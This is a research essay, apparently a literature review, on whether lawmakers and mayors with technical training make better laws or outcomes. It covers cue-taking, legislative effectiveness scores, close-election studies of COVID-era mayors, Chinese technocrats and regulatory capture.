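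If technology follows the same pattern, a technical background will matter most while an issue is unfamiliar, and a researcher who waits until dozens of states have acted will find little effect. The comparison is loose, though, because state legislatures have many lawyers who know criminal justice firsthand but very few engineers.

### Why colleagues might sign

Trained members may also matter because of how other people respond to them. *Why parties can benefit from promoting occupational diversity in legislatures* (Costa and Pereira, 2025) tests this with survey experiments in Germany, Sweden and the United States. Respondents read about a fictional legislator who supported an unpopular policy. Some, chosen at random, also learned that he had worked in the field concerned. The German legislator wanted to stop schools from making weak pupils repeat a year, while the American and Swedish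 ones wanted to restrict video medical appointments.

The figures below come from Costa and Pereira's 2024 draft of the article and show how much difference the legislator's profession made.

| Country | Respondents | Legislator's profession | How informed he seemed (0–10 scale) | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (first round) | 1,286 citizens | Professor | +0.84 | +6.6 percentage points |
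| United States | 2,000 citizens | Physician | +1.2 | +6.3 percentage points |
| Sweden | 1,250 politicians, mostly local | Physician | +1.3 in own party, +0.5 in another | No significant change |

Prestige doesn't seem to explain the German result. In a second round, with 1,316 new respondents, a legislator who taught in a secondary school was about as persuasive as a professor, and people thought him slightly better informed.

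The Swedish politicians come closest to real legislators deciding whom to follow. Learning that the proposer was a physician didn't significantly change their opinion of the policy, but it raised their willingness to co-sponsor it by 0.56 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect came mainly from members of the physician's own party, whose willingness rose by 0.9 points. The 0.3-point rise among members of other parties could easily be chance. Some politicians seem willing to sign a specialist's bill without being convinced by it. However, the question was hypothetical, and signing a real bill carries political risks.

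These experiments also show a danger, which is that a legislator's professional credibility can help a bill pass whether or not it deserves to. Respondents in each country read about the same policy whether or not the legislator had worked in the field, so any extra support was due to his profession. A physician with a bad proposal might have gained just as much. A legislator without the profession also couldn't easily catch up by arguing better. When the American legislator gave detailed reasons, respondents who didn't know of any medical career rated how informed he was at 5.2, but they gave a physician 5.7 for a brief statement.

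None of the invented legislators was an engineer or a programmer, so the results may not carry over to computing. Costa and Pereira also didn't test a legislator whose profession was unrelated to the policy, though they suggest others should. That test matters here because most technically trained legislators in the United States come from health care. If their credibility doesn't extend beyond medicine, most of them will have no special influence on technology law.

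### What a follower does to the voting record

Fong explains why a busy legislator would follow a colleague. When she has to vote on something she doesn't understand, she can study it, but she and her staff rarely have the time. She can skip the vote, but that looks bad to voters and wastes a chance to get the result she wants. She can also vote with her party, or find a colleague who understands the subject and shares most of her goals, and copy his vote. Copying works best when she trusts him and they can discuss his reasons.

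Fong found that when a legislator joined a committee midsession, past co-sponsors voted with that legislator more often on the committee's bills. Their rate of agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 73.5%. Fong's best estimate is that cues of this sort account for 18.4% of all voting decisions in Congress.

The effect was about 4.5 points between parties, but only 1.4 points and not statistically significant within them. An expert from a member's own party usually votes the way the party does, so following him seldom changes the member's vote. An expert from the other party is more likely to favor a different vote. This finding is compatible with the Swedish result, although it appears to be the opposite, because the Swedish respondents were judging a stranger from another party, whereas Fong's legislators were following someone whose bills they had already chosen to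 support. Legislators may have to trust an expert from another party before he can influence them.

Researchers have also given policy information to randomly chosen state legislators to see whether it reached their colleagues. It did, particularly among members who shared an office, according to the Niskanen Center's *When policymakers follow informed expertise*. On average, cues from colleagues added to other sources of expertise in the legislature and did not replace them. A knowledgeable colleague may therefore be useful even in a legislature with good staff.

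When colleagues follow a specialist, their votes resemble hers, so comparing the two hides her influence. Fong could detect it because he knew roughly when each member began to learn the new subject and could compare votes before and after. Researchers can't make that comparison for a chemist who earned her degree 20 years before entering politics, because any influence she has on her colleagues' votes is present from her first day in office.

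### How far their bills advance

Political scientists usually measure progress with a legislative effectiveness score. It credits each bill to its main sponsor and follows it through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and enactment. A purely commemorative bill, such as one naming a post office, has a weight of 1. An ordinary substantive bill has a weight of 5, and a substantive bill that attracted a lot of attention has a weight of 10. At each stage, the member's weighted bills are divided by the total for the whole chamber. In a chamber of N members,

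score = (N / 5) × (sum of the member's five shares).

The average score in any chamber is therefore always 1. Suppose that a member of a 100-seat chamber introduces four substantive bills and one commemorative bill, for a weighted total of 21. Two of the substantive bills receive action in committee, and one of these goes on to become law:

| Stage | Member's weighted total | Chamber's weighted total | Member's share |
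|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 21 | 2,100 | 1.00% |
| Action in committee | 10 | 1,000 | 1.00% |
| Action beyond committee | 5 | 500 | 1.00% |
| Passed the chamber | 5 | 400 | 1.25% |
| Became law | 5 | 200 | 2.50% |

The shares add up to 6.75%, which gives a score of 1.35. More than a third of the score comes from the last stage, because few bills get that far.

This is a sensible measure of how well members get their own bills passed, but it leaves out much of what a technically trained member might do best. She gets no credit for correcting a definition in someone else's bill, questioning a witness well or stopping a bill that could never have worked, and her score falls if she withdraws her own bill after finding a flaw in it. Co-sponsoring, where the British evidence of an effect is strongest, also earns no credit.

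*Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness* (Hansen and Treul, 2024) uses these scores to compare American state legislators from different occupations. The data cover 51,929 legislator-terms, so a person who served three terms appears three times. To find out whether people from fields close to lawmaking get more done, Hansen and Treul singled out law, government, and politics and advocacy, and grouped everyone else together.

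Lawyers had a predicted score of 1.28, people from politics and advocacy 0.99, former government employees 0.86, and members from all other occupations 1.02. These predictions are for a white man in the lower house who has no leadership post and whose party holds both the chamber and the governorship, so the fairest baseline is 1.02 rather than the overall mean of 1. The lawyers' lead of 0.26 over that baseline is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a real but moderate advantage, and it appeared at every stage from introduction to enactment. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness* (2025), a summary of the published version, also reports that only lawyers did better than their colleagues.

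Engineers, scientists and programmers are in the "all other" occupations group, along with farmers, teachers and shopkeepers, so this study can't show whether they do better or worse than the rest. Hansen and Treul give a reason not to expect much difference. A random lawyer may well have more lawmaking skills than a random IT specialist, but the IT specialists in a legislature chose to run and persuaded voters and party insiders to back them. They may be just as able as the lawyers who did the same.

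Their other results suggest that legislative experience in particular helps. New state senators who had served in the state's lower house scored 0.13 higher than new senators who hadn't, while former mayors, councillors and school board members did no better than complete beginners. Engineers in Congress often claim a general ability to solve problems, but if that ability mattered much, it should have raised the scores of some of these groups.

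A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for engineers of about 0.23, on scores with a standard deviation of about 1. This estimate uses the strict Rutgers rule, under which about one state legislator in 340 is an engineer. That would make roughly 150 of the 51,929 legislator-terms, giving the engineers' average a standard error of about 0.08. Repeated terms by the same people would raise the detectable advantage above 0.23, while a looser definition would lower it by adding more engineers.

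A technical background may help with only some bills, so it may not raise a legislator's overall score by as much as 0.23. If an engineer's technology bills do 50% better than average but make up only a fifth of her work, and her other bills are average, her overall score will be about 1.1. The study would probably miss this substantial effect on technology law.

Some evidence suggests that backgrounds do work in this narrower way. In *Instant Credibility* (2022), Makse found that state legislators from many different jobs can become credible policymakers in areas closely linked to those jobs, especially early in their legislative careers. This makes sense if professions help legislators by giving them credibility, because a new member has no legislative record for colleagues to judge. After several terms, they know whether her bills are worth supporting and learn less from her old job.

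### Elite universities, and what they show about selection

*Elite Education and Legislative Behavior in the U.S. Congress* (Volden, Wai and Wiseman, 2020) looks at education instead of occupation. It counts members as elite-educated if they attended a university, law school or business school that was consistently in the national top 20, whatever they studied. The results therefore don't directly measure the effect of technical training, but they are still a useful guide to how a degree might affect a bill's progress.

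Between 1973 and 2014, elite-educated members of the House of Representatives were about 12% more effective than their colleagues, an advantage equivalent to roughly two extra terms of seniority. There was no difference in the Senate. The House advantage was about 18% when Democrats controlled the chamber and 9% when Republicans did, though the 9% was not statistically significant.

Volden and colleagues don't claim that elite universities make people better legislators. Those universities admit people who were already likely to succeed, and their graduates in Congress are more liberal than other members of the same party. These graduates also propose more of the large reforms that do better when Democrats are in charge. The same cautions would apply to a study that found engineers or scientists unusually effective.

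Elite-educated members were also more successful when they had larger networks of similarly educated colleagues. If scientists and engineers benefit from each other in the same way, the 15 or so in Congress may be too few to show it, and results from today's Congress would understate what a larger group could do. This is speculative, because graduates of famous universities have more in common than a degree.

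It is unclear whether legislators can learn the same skills after they are elected. In the Niskanen Center's *Can We Make Legislators More Effective?*, the political scientist Mackenzie Dobson reports that training programmes for state legislators didn't make them more effective than untrained colleagues. The positions that members held and competition between the parties mattered most. Effectiveness here means advancing bills, however, so a short course on cryptography might save a member from a serious mistake without raising her effectiveness score.

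### What would count as a good bill

In this section, a bill is good if its text fits the facts, people can apply it, and it achieves its stated aim, whether or not that aim is a good one. Someone who opposes a ban on facial recognition can still agree that one draft of the ban is better than another.

Effectiveness scores don't measure the quality of bills. They give extra weight to "significant" bills, but a bill counts as significant in the states if newspapers covered it, and in Congress if it appeared in a yearly review of major legislation. A badly drafted law on a famous subject would therefore get the highest weight. The scores also don't show why former government employees score low. They may be poor at getting bills through, or they may know how agencies work and refuse to promise what an agency can't deliver.

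The most direct way to measure quality is to check the definitions. Suppose a bill aims to regulate software that decides who gets a loan, and defines it as any "automated process that evaluates a person". A specialist can see that this also covers a spam filter that assesses senders, and perhaps a spreadsheet that adds up exam marks. Such errors are fairly easy to identify, and technical knowledge ought to help most in avoiding them. But a narrow definition may be deliberate. A sponsor who needs a company's support might exempt its product, and a reader who sees only the text would count the exemption as a mistake.

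Later corrections are easier to count. If a legislature has to amend a law within two years because nobody could comply with it, the original text was probably poor. But counting every amendment would be misleading, because legislatures are more likely to revisit laws that matter, and a useless law that nobody enforces may never need correcting. Even a well-written law may need regular updates if the technology changes quickly, so researchers would have to separate corrections of mistakes in the original text from responses to new products.

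Court rulings are another measure of a law's quality, since a judge who strikes down a law or finds it too vague to enforce has identified a serious defect. But a law reaches court only if someone has the money and motive to challenge it, and laws that burden large technology companies are more likely to be challenged than laws that burden small firms. Many of the defects will also be constitutional. An engineer may write a technically sound restriction on software that violates free speech, so a lawyer would probably do better on this measure.

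People most want to know whether a law achieved its aim. To test a data security law meant to reduce breaches, researchers could compare breaches in states that passed it with breaches in similar states that didn't. But the result would depend on enforcement, budgets and the behaviour of firms as well as on the law's text. A good law may fail for lack of inspectors, or breaches may fall after a poor one because companies were already improving their security. It may also take years to find out, by which time the technology has changed.

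No study appears to have applied any of these measures to legislators' technical backgrounds. Goodwin and Bates traced the influence of scientist MPs on the rules for embryo research, but they didn't measure whether that influence improved the drafting of the resulting Act. The main reason for wanting more technically trained members is the claim that they write better technology law, but that claim remains untested, and there is no evidence against it either.

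### A study that could test it

The American states are the best place to start, because dozens of them legislate on the same subjects at about the same time. Researchers could choose four or five subjects, such as data breaches, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and collect every bill introduced on them over ten years, including the ones that failed. AI bills would also work, since their reach depends heavily on how they define the systems they cover. Researchers would record each sponsor's degrees and jobs separately and separate medicine from computing and engineering.

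Before reading any of the bills, researchers would list about 20 real products for each subject. The list would include products that almost any bill on the subject should cover, harmless products that it shouldn't, and hard cases. Specialists would then read each bill without the sponsor's name, party or state, and decide which products it covers and whether a company could do what it requires. They would judge the bill against its own stated purpose. At least two specialists with different political views would read each bill, because people who dislike a law find faults in it more readily.

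Legislators copy many bills from other states or from interest groups, so a member who introduces a copied text deserves neither the credit nor the blame for its definitions. Software that compares texts can find these copies. Researchers could then see whether members with technical training choose better texts to copy and whether they correct mistakes that their colleagues leave in.

The study would compare bills on the same subject by members of the same party in similar states. If trained members sponsored 200 of the bills and others sponsored 2,000, and each bill were independent of the rest, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in quality of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Rutgers counted 94 scientists and engineers in state legislatures in March 2025, so 200 bills would mean about two each. That seems achievable over ten years, but bills by the same sponsor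 will resemble one another, so the study would need more bills to reach the same precision.

Close elections help to remove selection effects, so comparing districts that narrowly elected an engineer with those that narrowly rejected one could show whether engineers introduce more technology bills. The same comparison wouldn't cleanly measure differences in the quality of those bills, because many of the non-engineers who won would never introduce a technology bill. The few who did would be unusually interested in technology, and perhaps unusually well informed.

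Researchers could better separate a member's training from her choice of subject by studying committees. They could compare bills' text before and after committee, and see whether committees correct more errors when a trained member joins partway through a session. Such arrivals are rare in Congress. Fong found 289 midsession appointments in 36 years, and only about eight would have gone to scientists or engineers if they had received them in proportion to their current numbers. There could be many more cases in state legislatures.

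Even then, a correction in committee might come from the trained member, a lobbyist or a committee staff lawyer, and researchers can't tell which from the published text. They would need the drafting files or interviews with the people who were present.

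## Mayors and national leaders with technical training

Decisions are much easier to trace to a mayor than to a legislator. A mayor can often order people to wear masks on her own authority, and researchers can then compare deaths in her town with deaths elsewhere. In a legislature, hundreds of members share responsibility for a law, and its effects may take years to appear. The best attempts to separate the effects of technical training from those of the places that elect trained people therefore concern mayors.

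Findings about mayors may not apply to legislators. A mayor can act on what she knows, while a legislator has to persuade colleagues first. Mayors also spend much of their time running services and responding to events, whereas legislators write rules for others to carry out. Training would therefore probably affect a mayor's results more clearly than a legislator's. Finding no effect among mayors would be somewhat discouraging for the idea of electing more engineers to legislatures, and finding one would be only mildly encouraging.

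### How a close election can stand in for an experiment

Towns that elect engineers may be richer than other towns or have better hospitals. Comparing only towns where such a candidate narrowly won or narrowly lost reduces this problem, and researchers call the method regression discontinuity. Dos Passos and Cubillos (2023), in *When Science Strikes Back*, a conference paper, used this method to test whether Brazilian mayors with a STEM background reduced deaths from COVID-19. They worked as follows:

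1. They selected municipalities where a STEM candidate came first or second in the 2016 mayoral election, leaving out those that needed a second round. This gave 98.
2. They calculated the STEM candidate's margin over the rival. It was positive in the 44 towns where the STEM candidate won and negative in the 54 where the STEM candidate lost.
3. They kept only the close races. Rain on election day could reverse a one-point result, so towns just above and just below zero should be alike. A wider window adds towns but makes them less alike. A standard procedure for balancing the two gave a window of about 7.5 points on either side, which left 35 towns.
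4. They fitted a straight line to the relationship between margin and deaths on each side of zero, giving the closest races the most weight. The gap between the two lines at zero is the estimated effect.

In symbols,

deaths = a + b × STEM + c × margin + d × (STEM × margin) + adjustments,

where STEM is 1 if the STEM candidate won and 0 otherwise. At a margin of zero the terms with c and d disappear, so b is the gap. The adjustments were for the state and the mayor's age. Dos Passos and Cubillos estimated that electing the STEM candidate led to 103 fewer deaths per 100,000 people between March and November 2020, with a standard error of 40. By the usual standards, this is a highly significant result.

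To count as STEM, a candidate needed both a STEM degree and at least six months in a STEM job. Physicians did not count, and most of the mayors who qualified were civil or agroforestry engineers. Degrees were hard to check, and Dos Passos and Cubillos found information for only 188 of the 401 candidates in their wider data. They used a machine-learning model to classify the rest, so some labels are probably wrong.

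### An effect larger than the average death rate

The estimated reduction in deaths is larger than the average death rate in the 54 towns with non-STEM mayors, which was 80 per 100,000. The estimated reduction in hospitalisations, 376 per 100,000, also exceeds the average of 304.

This is not impossible, because the estimate applies to tied elections, while the averages cover all the towns. Deaths ranged from 0 to 261 per 100,000, and towns where a STEM candidate barely lost may have had unusually high death rates. But even if those towns had 120 deaths per 100,000, a STEM mayor would have had to prevent 86% of them. It is hard to believe a mayor could do this with mask rules and closures, especially when state governors were setting their own rules.

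The raw averages also point in the opposite direction from the result, with 95 deaths per 100,000 in towns with STEM mayors and 80 in the others. This difference could easily be chance, and the averages include landslide elections, so they do not refute the result. The finding therefore depends entirely on the adjustments and on the slopes of two lines near a zero margin of victory. Adjusting for state leaves particularly few towns to compare with each other. In a related regression on 52 towns, the reported degrees of freedom imply 16 states, or about three towns in each.

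The results for the mayors' policies are even less plausible. Dos Passos and Cubillos had data on five measures, such as requiring masks and restricting public transport. They estimated that STEM mayors adopted 2.19 more of these measures than non-STEM mayors, who averaged 3.92 in close races. That would put STEM mayors at about 6.1 measures out of five. They also estimated that having a STEM mayor raised the probability of restricting public transport by 116 percentage points, although a probability cannot rise by more than 100. The estimates came from between 22 and 31 towns, and the impossible values suggest that the method extrapolated further than so few towns could support.

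Dos Passos and Cubillos estimate about 80 fewer deaths with a fixed window of 10 points, but the result is not statistically significant in windows narrower than about three points or as wide as about 15. They also say their results are not an argument for electing more scientists, since giving research to mayors directly might work as well.

### How small samples exaggerate

The standard error was 40 deaths per 100,000, so an estimated effect had to exceed about 78 to be statistically significant. Towns with non-STEM mayors averaged 80 deaths per 100,000. An estimated benefit could therefore be significant only if it implied that STEM mayors prevented nearly all of those deaths.

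If the true effect was smaller, most studies of this size would miss it, and the few that detected it would do so because chance had pushed their estimates far from it. The table shows what to expect with a standard error of 40 and normally distributed errors.

| True reduction in deaths per 100,000 | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant estimates | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
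| 10 | 6% | 94 | 9 times |
| 20 | 8% | 96 | 5 times |
| 40 | 17% | 99 | 2.5 times |

A true reduction of 20 would be a quarter of the average death rate, a remarkable achievement for a mayor. Only one study in 12 would find a significant effect, though, and the estimate would typically be close to the one Dos Passos and Cubillos found. About one in 11 of those significant results would have the wrong sign. Their estimate is therefore what we would expect from a modest effect exaggerated by chance. If there were no effect, a similar estimate would still appear about one time in 20, and more often if researchers tried several windows and definitions.

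A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that...* (2020), discusses a published finding that winning a close election makes US governors live five to ten years longer. Like the result for Brazilian mayors, this finding was statistically significant, but the post rejects it, first of all because it defies common sense.

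### What a tie says about the candidates

A larger sample would solve the problem of exaggeration, but not the one that Marshall (2024) raises in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?* (American Journal of Political Science). Close elections make the towns alike but tend to make the candidates different.

Suppose voters like engineers enough to add four points to their margin. An engineer who only ties with a lawyer must have lost those four points for other reasons, such as inexperience, unpopular views or bad luck. Marshall calls the traits that offset the advantage "compensating differentials". In a simple version of Marshall's model, if traits and luck contribute equally to the rest of the variation in margins, each accounts for two of the four points, so tied engineers are on average two points less appealing than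 their opponents in other respects. This would happen even if engineering degrees were assigned at random.

A close-election study can misjudge the benefit of engineering training if it doesn't account for competence, which wins votes and also saves lives. If voters favor engineers, opponents who nearly tie with them will tend to be more competent, and the study will understate the benefit. It will overstate the benefit if voters distrust engineers, because the engineers who still make the race close will tend to be unusually able.

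Adjusting for the candidates' other traits does not remove the problem. If a researcher compares only engineers and lawyers with the same experience, the candidates must still have tied for some reason, so they differ instead in a trait that nobody measured. Dos Passos and Cubillos estimated that the STEM winners of close races were nearly seven years older than the other winners. They adjusted for age, got much the same result and concluded that unobserved characteristics of STEM mayors were responsible. Training might be one of them, but so might many other traits. In the 2022 manuscript of the article, Marshall reviewed 126 published studies of this kind and found that 118 did not even loosely acknowledge the problem.

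Mayors' traits can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the election. Across the 98 Brazilian towns, 2% of STEM mayors were women, compared with 15% of other mayors. That could matter if women governed differently in the pandemic, but the evidence is mixed. *Women's Leadership During the COVID-19 Crisis*, another close-election study from Brazil, found fewer deaths under women mayors, while *Gender and Electoral Incentives* (2022) found more deaths under them in at least part of 2020.

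The best reply is to ask instead what happens when a town elects the engineer on the ballot, with all his other traits, rather than his opponent. A close election can show this. *Seeing like a district*, a response to Marshall, accepts that the method does not isolate a single trait but defends its use for comparing types of candidate. Marshall agrees that such comparisons can be useful, for instance to a party deciding whether to recruit university graduates.

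This reply works for some purposes. A party that nominates an engineer gets all his traits together, so it may not care whether his degree or his temperament saves lives. But the engineers in close races may differ from those the party could recruit for safe seats. Someone who wants to know whether statistics courses would improve sitting politicians still learns almost nothing, because a course changes only one trait.

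### Graduates and health professionals as mayors

*The Demographic Impact of Leadership* (Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini, 2025), a much larger study from Italy, adopts this broader reading from the start. It treats a university degree in any subject as a sign of a bundle of traits, so a classicist is in the same group as an engineer. It covers 2,545 municipalities where a candidate with a degree had run against one without. It measures excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without a pandemic, to avoid relying on COVID-19 testing, which varied from place to place.

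In the first wave, from March to early May 2020, municipalities that narrowly elected the graduate had 60 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 than those that narrowly elected the non-graduate, a reduction of about 65%. The two groups showed no sign of a difference in the six weeks before the pandemic. Mattioli and colleagues found no significant effect in the second wave, which they attribute to clearer rules and a larger role for national and regional government.

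This is better evidence than the Brazilian study, but it is still shaky. With a standard error of 29, an estimate had to exceed 56 to be significant. This one barely did, so it is probably exaggerated too. The contrast between the waves is weaker than it sounds, because the second-wave estimate was 26 fewer deaths with a standard error of 57, which is compatible with no effect or with one twice as large as in the first wave. Mattioli and colleagues also calculate that Italy would have had 20,000 fewer excess deaths if its non-graduate mayors had had different characteristics, but that calculation applies an uncertain estimate from close races to every non-graduate mayor in the country.

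If graduates do govern better, the advantage does not seem to be general. Bastos and Sánchez (2024), in *The effects of educated leaders on policy and politics*, applied the same method to Brazilian municipalities between 2000 and 2008. Highly educated mayors spent public money differently but did not achieve better results on a range of measures. The estimates even suggest that they harmed economic growth and children's health. Voters were no more likely to re-elect them. Education may help in an emergency, when nobody has written the rules yet, but not in ordinary times. That would reconcile the Brazilian and Italian results and would be relevant to new technology, but two studies from different countries are too few to establish it.

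Brazil is a good place to test whether mayors who had worked in health care do better at protecting health, because municipalities there provide primary care and run most public health facilities. *Destined to Save Lives* (Nascimento, 2023), a master's dissertation, used annual data for each municipality from 2005 to 2019 to compare places that narrowly elected a candidate from a health profession with places that narrowly rejected one. The professions included physicians, nurses, dentists and psychologists. Death rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of municipalities in any age group.

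| Mayors studied | Observations in close races | Average deaths per 100,000 | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM degree and job, Brazil, 2020 | 35 | 80 (COVID-19) | −103 | −181 to −25 |
| Any university degree, Italy, spring 2020 | 1,490 | 93 (excess deaths) | −60 | −116 to −4 |
| Health profession, Brazil, 2005–2019 | 6,495 | 276 (ages 15 to 59) | −4 | −15 to +8 |

This null result is informative because the range in the last row is narrow enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 6% in deaths among adults under 60. The figures for infants rule out a reduction of more than about 3%. However, mayors have limited influence over mortality in a four-year term, and health professionals in office may have improved things that death rates do not capture.

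Mayors with technical training may have changed priorities, as the share of municipal spending that went to health rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 21%. Nascimento dismisses this because it is not statistically significant in a narrower window, but the estimate there is almost as large (0.85 points), though less precise. A small shift in priorities with no visible change in results would fit the British evidence on private members' bills, where MPs who had both studied and worked in STEM devoted more of their proposals to STEM.

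### Do engineers govern China?

National leaders are harder to study than mayors because each country has so few of them. Dos Passos and Cubillos begin their paper with Angela Merkel. A magazine article had credited her scientific training for Germany's handling of the pandemic, but nobody can observe how Germany would have handled it in 2020 under a chancellor who had studied law. China is a more popular example because its government is supposedly made up of engineers.

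That was true twenty years ago. In *Chinese Technocrats 2.0*, Li (2022) counts leaders as technocrats only if they trained in engineering or natural science and also worked in a technical profession. By that definition, technocrats held 18 of the 24 seats in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, in 2002. They held 13 of 25 in 2007, four in 2012 and two in 2017. Xi Jinping does not qualify. He studied chemical engineering, but according to a Brookings profile he then became a personal secretary to the defence minister.

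The number of technocrats rose again in October 2022, when 13 new members joined a Politburo of 24. Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* counts five technocrats among the new members, while the South China Morning Post's *Chinese President Xi Jinping looks to fresh faces to confront new term* counts at least six. The counts probably differ because the Asia Society includes only people with a background in military industry. Ding Xuexiang, one of the two technocrats of 2017, kept his seat, so the total was at least seven, or 29%. This share is large by international standards but far from a majority.

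Some accounts seem to contradict this history because they describe different groups. MacroPolo's *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022) reports that technocrats became much scarcer under Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012, although his first Politburo was full of them. MacroPolo counted provincial leaders, among whom technocrats declined first. *China's new scientists* (Yu, 2023) describes the Politburo as long dominated by economic technocrats, whom Li's definition excludes. An altered copy of the MacroPolo article, dated April 2023, says that 75% of Politburo members have STEM backgrounds. That figure is unreliable because it does not appear in the original, although it happens to match Li's count for 2002.

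Even with reliable counts, comparing China with the United States cannot show what engineers do differently in office, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. China has a single ruling party that appoints its leaders, and its economy and history have been very different. Any of these differences could explain why it builds railways quickly or regulates technology companies as it does.

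Comparing China with itself over time holds more constant, and the number of technocrats fell sharply, from 18 to two. But the party chose its leaders to suit its plans. MacroPolo suggests that Hu's government wanted officials who could manage investment and growth, while Xi's wanted people who could carry out a technology strategy. The supply of candidates also mattered, because many officials of Hu's time had missed out on university during the Cultural Revolution.

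Technology policy can lead to the appointment of a leader with technical training, which makes it easy to mistake the direction of cause. Xu Dazhe, who had spent 32 years in the aerospace industry, became governor of Hunan province in 2016 and made aerospace supply chains a priority. But the government had chosen Hunan as a test area for its satellite navigation system three years earlier, so the existing policy may have led to his appointment.

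## Industry influence on lawmakers who know the industry

Xu Dazhe may have known better than most which aerospace projects deserved support, but he may also have been favoring his former colleagues. The same doubt applies to any legislator who learned about a technology by working for the companies that sell it. The case for electing such people assumes that the benefit of their knowledge outweighs the harm from any loyalty to their old industry.

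### Three routes to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads lawmakers or regulators to serve that industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that industries generally acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit.

To show capture, one must show that a law benefits an industry, that it harms the public, and that the industry's influence is the reason for it. Tougher penalties for insurance fraud, for example, help insurers, but they also help honest customers, who would otherwise pay for the fraud through their premiums. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's similar warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture.

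The most familiar way industry influences legislators is through material reward. A legislator may own shares in a company, want its campaign money or hope for a job there after leaving office. This kind of influence includes AI companies' election spending and the prospect of a lobbying career for legislative staff.

Industry can also gain influence because legislators depend on it for information. A legislator who wants to know what a rule would cost, or whether a product could comply with it, often has to ask the company that makes the product. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one version of this "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage from the volume of technical material they submit. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that campaigners can also shape how lawmakers see an unfamiliar technology, and that industry lobbyists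 then influence the resulting rules in their own favor.

Influence can also work through a shared outlook. *What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?* (Hansen, Carnes and Gray, 2018) gives the example of a legislator who is a retired teacher and fights for higher teachers' pay. She gains nothing from it, but her career shaped her opinion of what teachers deserve. Nobody has to pay or mislead a legislator like her, and she may believe she is serving the public.

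Technical knowledge should make a legislator less dependent on the industry's information, because she can check some of it herself. It doesn't make her less susceptible to material rewards, and a career in the industry may strengthen the outlook she shares with it. The ideal legislator would therefore have technical knowledge but no career in the industry, but such people are hard to find when a technology is changing fast. Von Knebel, in a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some of the risks of AI. Most of those people work for the companies the law would govern.

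### A lobbyist who always says the same thing

Suppose a lobbyist tells a legislator that a proposed safety rule would cost far more than it is worth. He says this about every rule, and it is true of 30% of them. The legislator knows his habits, so she checks the claim. If it is false, she finds the flaw with probability q, and she never mistakes a true claim for a false one. How confident should she be that the claim is true if she finds no flaw?

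Out of 100 rules, his claim is true of 30, and all 30 of these claims survive her check. It is false of the other 70, and 70 × (1 − q) of these false claims get past her. The probability that a surviving claim is true is therefore

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − q)).

The table assumes she drops a rule when she thinks it is more likely than not to be too costly. A wrong decision means dropping a good rule or keeping a bad one.

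| Chance of catching a false claim (q) | Surviving claims, out of 100 | Belief in a surviving claim | Rules dropped | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 46% | 0 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 81% | 37 | 7 |

A legislator who can't catch any false claims learns nothing from the lobbyist, since he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Without help from someone else, her best option is to ignore him and keep every rule, which is a mistake 30 times in 100, compared with 70 times if she trusts him and drops every rule.

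The expert in the last row is much harder to fool, because she catches 63 of the 70 false claims. When she finds no flaw in a claim, she has good reason to think there isn't one, so she believes it far more strongly than her colleagues do. She sides with the lobbyist on 37 rules, while a sceptical colleague with no technical knowledge never sides with him. A researcher who only counted their votes would conclude that the industry had captured the expert, although she makes less than a quarter as many mistakes as the sceptic.

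The expert's advantage depends on how accurately she judges her own ability to spot false claims. Suppose she thinks she catches 90% of them, but her training is 20 years old and she now catches only half. She will then drop all 65 rules whose claims she doesn't reject, and 35 of those claims are false. She would have made only 30 mistakes by ignoring the lobbyist. A physician who is too confident about encryption could make the same error.

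A shared outlook would instead change what she believes before the lobbyist says anything. If a career in the industry has convinced her that 60% of such claims are true, and she catches half of the false ones, she will give a claim she finds no flaw in a 75% chance of being true, rather than 46%. She may also look less hard for flaws in arguments she has heard from colleagues for years, in which case she would be least likely to catch false claims from the industry she knows best.

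The example leaves out the lobbyist's response. If legislators stop meeting with him once they catch him in a falsehood, he has a reason to be more honest with an expert, which may also give her colleagues better information.

### Insurers who make insurance law

Industry groups took an interest in legislators' occupations before most political scientists did. In the 1960s and 1970s the Insurance Information Institute, which represents large American insurers, began collecting data on how many state legislators came from the insurance industry. Hansen and colleagues tested whether these legislators help the industry. Insurance law resembles technology law in some ways, although insurance experience is not a technical background. Insurance bills are often highly technical and few newspapers cover them, so a legislator who understands them has room to influence them.

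Hansen and colleagues recorded legislators' main occupations in 30 states and found 3,706 insurance bills from 2011 and 2012. Insurance professionals made up 2.56% of the average legislature but were primary sponsors of 6.31% of the bills. They sponsored, co-sponsored or sat on the sponsoring committee for 13.11% of the bills, about five times their share of seats.

The fivefold figure is misleading, because many people can be involved in one bill. If every bill carried five names picked at random, about 12% of bills would include at least one insurance professional. The figure for primary sponsors is a fairer comparison. It could also arise without industry influence, since legislators tend to propose bills on subjects they know.

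Hansen and colleagues classified each bill by whether it would raise or lower insurance companies' profits. Requiring insurers to cover a medical procedure counted as anti-industry, for example, and reducing their liability counted as pro-industry. A research assistant coded 500 bills, and a text-analysis program trained on 400 of them classified the bills the assistant had not coded. Of the bills backed by insurance professionals, 48.8% were pro-industry, compared with 41.7% of other bills. Even the insurance professionals therefore backed slightly more anti-industry bills than pro-industry ones.

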